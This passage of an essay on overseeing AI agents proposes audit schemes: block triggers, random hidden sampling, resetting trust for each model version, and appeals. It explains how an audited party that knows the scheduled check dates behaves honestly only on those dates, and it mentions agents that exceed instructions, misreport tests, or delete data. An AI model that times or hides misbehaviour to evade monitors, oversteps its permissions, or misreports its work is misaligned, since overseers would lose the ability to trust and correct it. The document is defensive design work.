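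The extra scrutiny is also brief. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt, and people approve most prompts. If an agent is running unattended and can't ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The rule doesn't carry anything over to the next session, so to detect a fault that shows up once in each of 50 sessions, the company would have to keep its own count of blocks per 1,000 actions for each model version.

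Auto mode still depends partly on the model's identity, because it works only with supported versions. A supported model can start with light checks, and Anthropic uses its behaviour to decide whether it keeps them.

Using past behaviour to trigger extra checks works only if the initial checks are hard to predict. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a firm that reports to an auditor 12 times and can overstate its results. One auditor checked two scheduled reports and, after finding a discrepancy, checked every later one. This caught a firm that always overstated its results. But a firm that knew the two dates reported honestly on them and overstated its results in the other ten reports, without ever triggering the extra checks. Another auditor, which picked four reports at random and kept the choice private,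 caught the firm in all 30 runs.

The simulation also included a firm that hid its overstatement by basing its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which widened the auditor's margin of error. The auditor could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of cases. The firms are invented and follow fixed strategies, and the simulation leaves out model version changes. Still, it suggests that the company should publish what triggers extra checks but keep the random draw secret. The IRS likewise keeps the details of its selection rules confidential so that taxpayers can't manipulate them.

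### When should suspicion and trust expire?

The company could start every new version at the same level of checking, for instance by having reviewers read 10 percent of its sessions, regardless of whether it trusted the previous version. It would then lighten or increase the checks based on how the new version behaved. A developer with a poor reputation would have a reason to fix its model, and a developer with a good reputation couldn't rely on old results.

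How soon a model can qualify for lighter checks depends on how much it is used. If reviewers read a tenth of its sessions, a model that runs 1,000 sessions a day would take a month to reach 3,000 clean reviews, enough to put the upper limit on its incident rate at one in 1,000. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol after about two months, so a version might have lighter checks for only half its life. At 100 sessions a day, collecting the same evidence would take 300 days, and most versions would be replaced before they got past the starting level of checks. In practice, a small company would end up with uniform checks unless it relied on tests.

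If extra checks expired automatically with each new version, a developer could also escape them by releasing a trivial update. The company can prevent this by retesting the new version on the task that caused the trouble. For example, if the old version deleted a personal folder while setting up a temporary directory, the company should have the new version repeat that job in a sandbox and keep the extra approvals until it succeeds reliably. The rest of the old record can still inform a first estimate, but a modest number of new tests should outweigh it.

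### Who can contest a finding?

Taxpayers who disagree with an audit can appeal to a separate office within the IRS or go to court. The closest published proposal for AI developers, which nobody has tested, would audit their staff rather than their agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) suggests that independent auditors question AI researchers about work that AI did for them. If the researchers couldn't explain the work, it would stop until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything, and the team could appeal.

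A developer contesting a finding about its model would need the logs, the permissions and the exact model version. With these, the developer might show that a harness had switched models halfway through, or that the user had authorised the deletion. Extra approvals should usually stay in place during the appeal, because they are a small burden and a real fault could do damage in the meantime. Excluding the model altogether is more serious, so a customer should hear the developer's explanation first unless the danger is urgent.

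Appeals can distort the record too. Developers will contest findings against them but never a session that reviewers wrongly marked as clean. A developer with a large legal team may also contest more findings than one with a small team. To help correct for this, the company could have a second reviewer reread a random sample of every model's sessions, including those marked as clean, without knowing which model was involved.

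### Is it worth the trouble?

Random reviews take time that reviewers could spend on flagged actions. If one in six flagged actions is harmful, a company that moves 20 of its 200 daily reviews from flagged actions to random ones will miss about three harmful actions a day. Congress and others have pressed the IRS to cut its random audits, partly because they burden honest taxpayers.

 

That burden is much smaller for AI agents. Reading a finished session delays nobody, so the company can do its random reviews when staff have time and keep live approvals for the actions with the greatest expected loss, in line with Meng's airport result. But it can't copy the IRS's 2 percent share, which tells the IRS a lot because it amounts to about 15,000 audits a year. A company with 200 reviews a day would do only four random ones, or about 120 per model in three months. Even if all 120 were clean, a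 model could still be overstepping in 2.5 percent of its sessions.

A harder objection is that the worst harms are too rare to measure with any practical number of audits. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work is faulty. To have the same chance of finding a harm that occurs in one session in 10,000, a company would need to review about 46,000 sessions. Random audits are useful for common problems, such as agents that exceed their instructions or misreport their tests. For rare harms, such as the deletion of a production database, the company has to rely on the common minimum of backups, restricted permissions and approvals, which works without an estimate of any model's risk.

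Strict criteria can also prevent experienced officials from using their judgement. In Gujarat, inspectors did better when they chose which plants to visit than when plants were assigned at random, and the escalating penalties for polluting plants in the US depend partly on regulators' decisions. A regulator could keep some checks to use at its discretion, provided it records the reason for each one and leaves those results out of comparisons between models. After a year or so, it could use the random sample to tell whether officials find more harm by following their hunches than by following the published criteria.

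A small company has good reason not to adopt all five parts, because someone has to maintain the criteria, track versions, record the probability of each review and answer appeals. A government or a cloud provider that offers dozens of models could spread that work over many customers. A company with three models could start with the common minimum and a random sample, then add extra checks if the sample shows a difference large enough to matter.

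No published study appears to have tested the whole combination on AI agents. The tax results come from a different kind of misconduct, the research on exploration is mostly theoretical, and Claude Code's trigger works within a single session. A company that adopts the scheme should therefore expect to change its review rates and thresholds once it has a few months of its own data.
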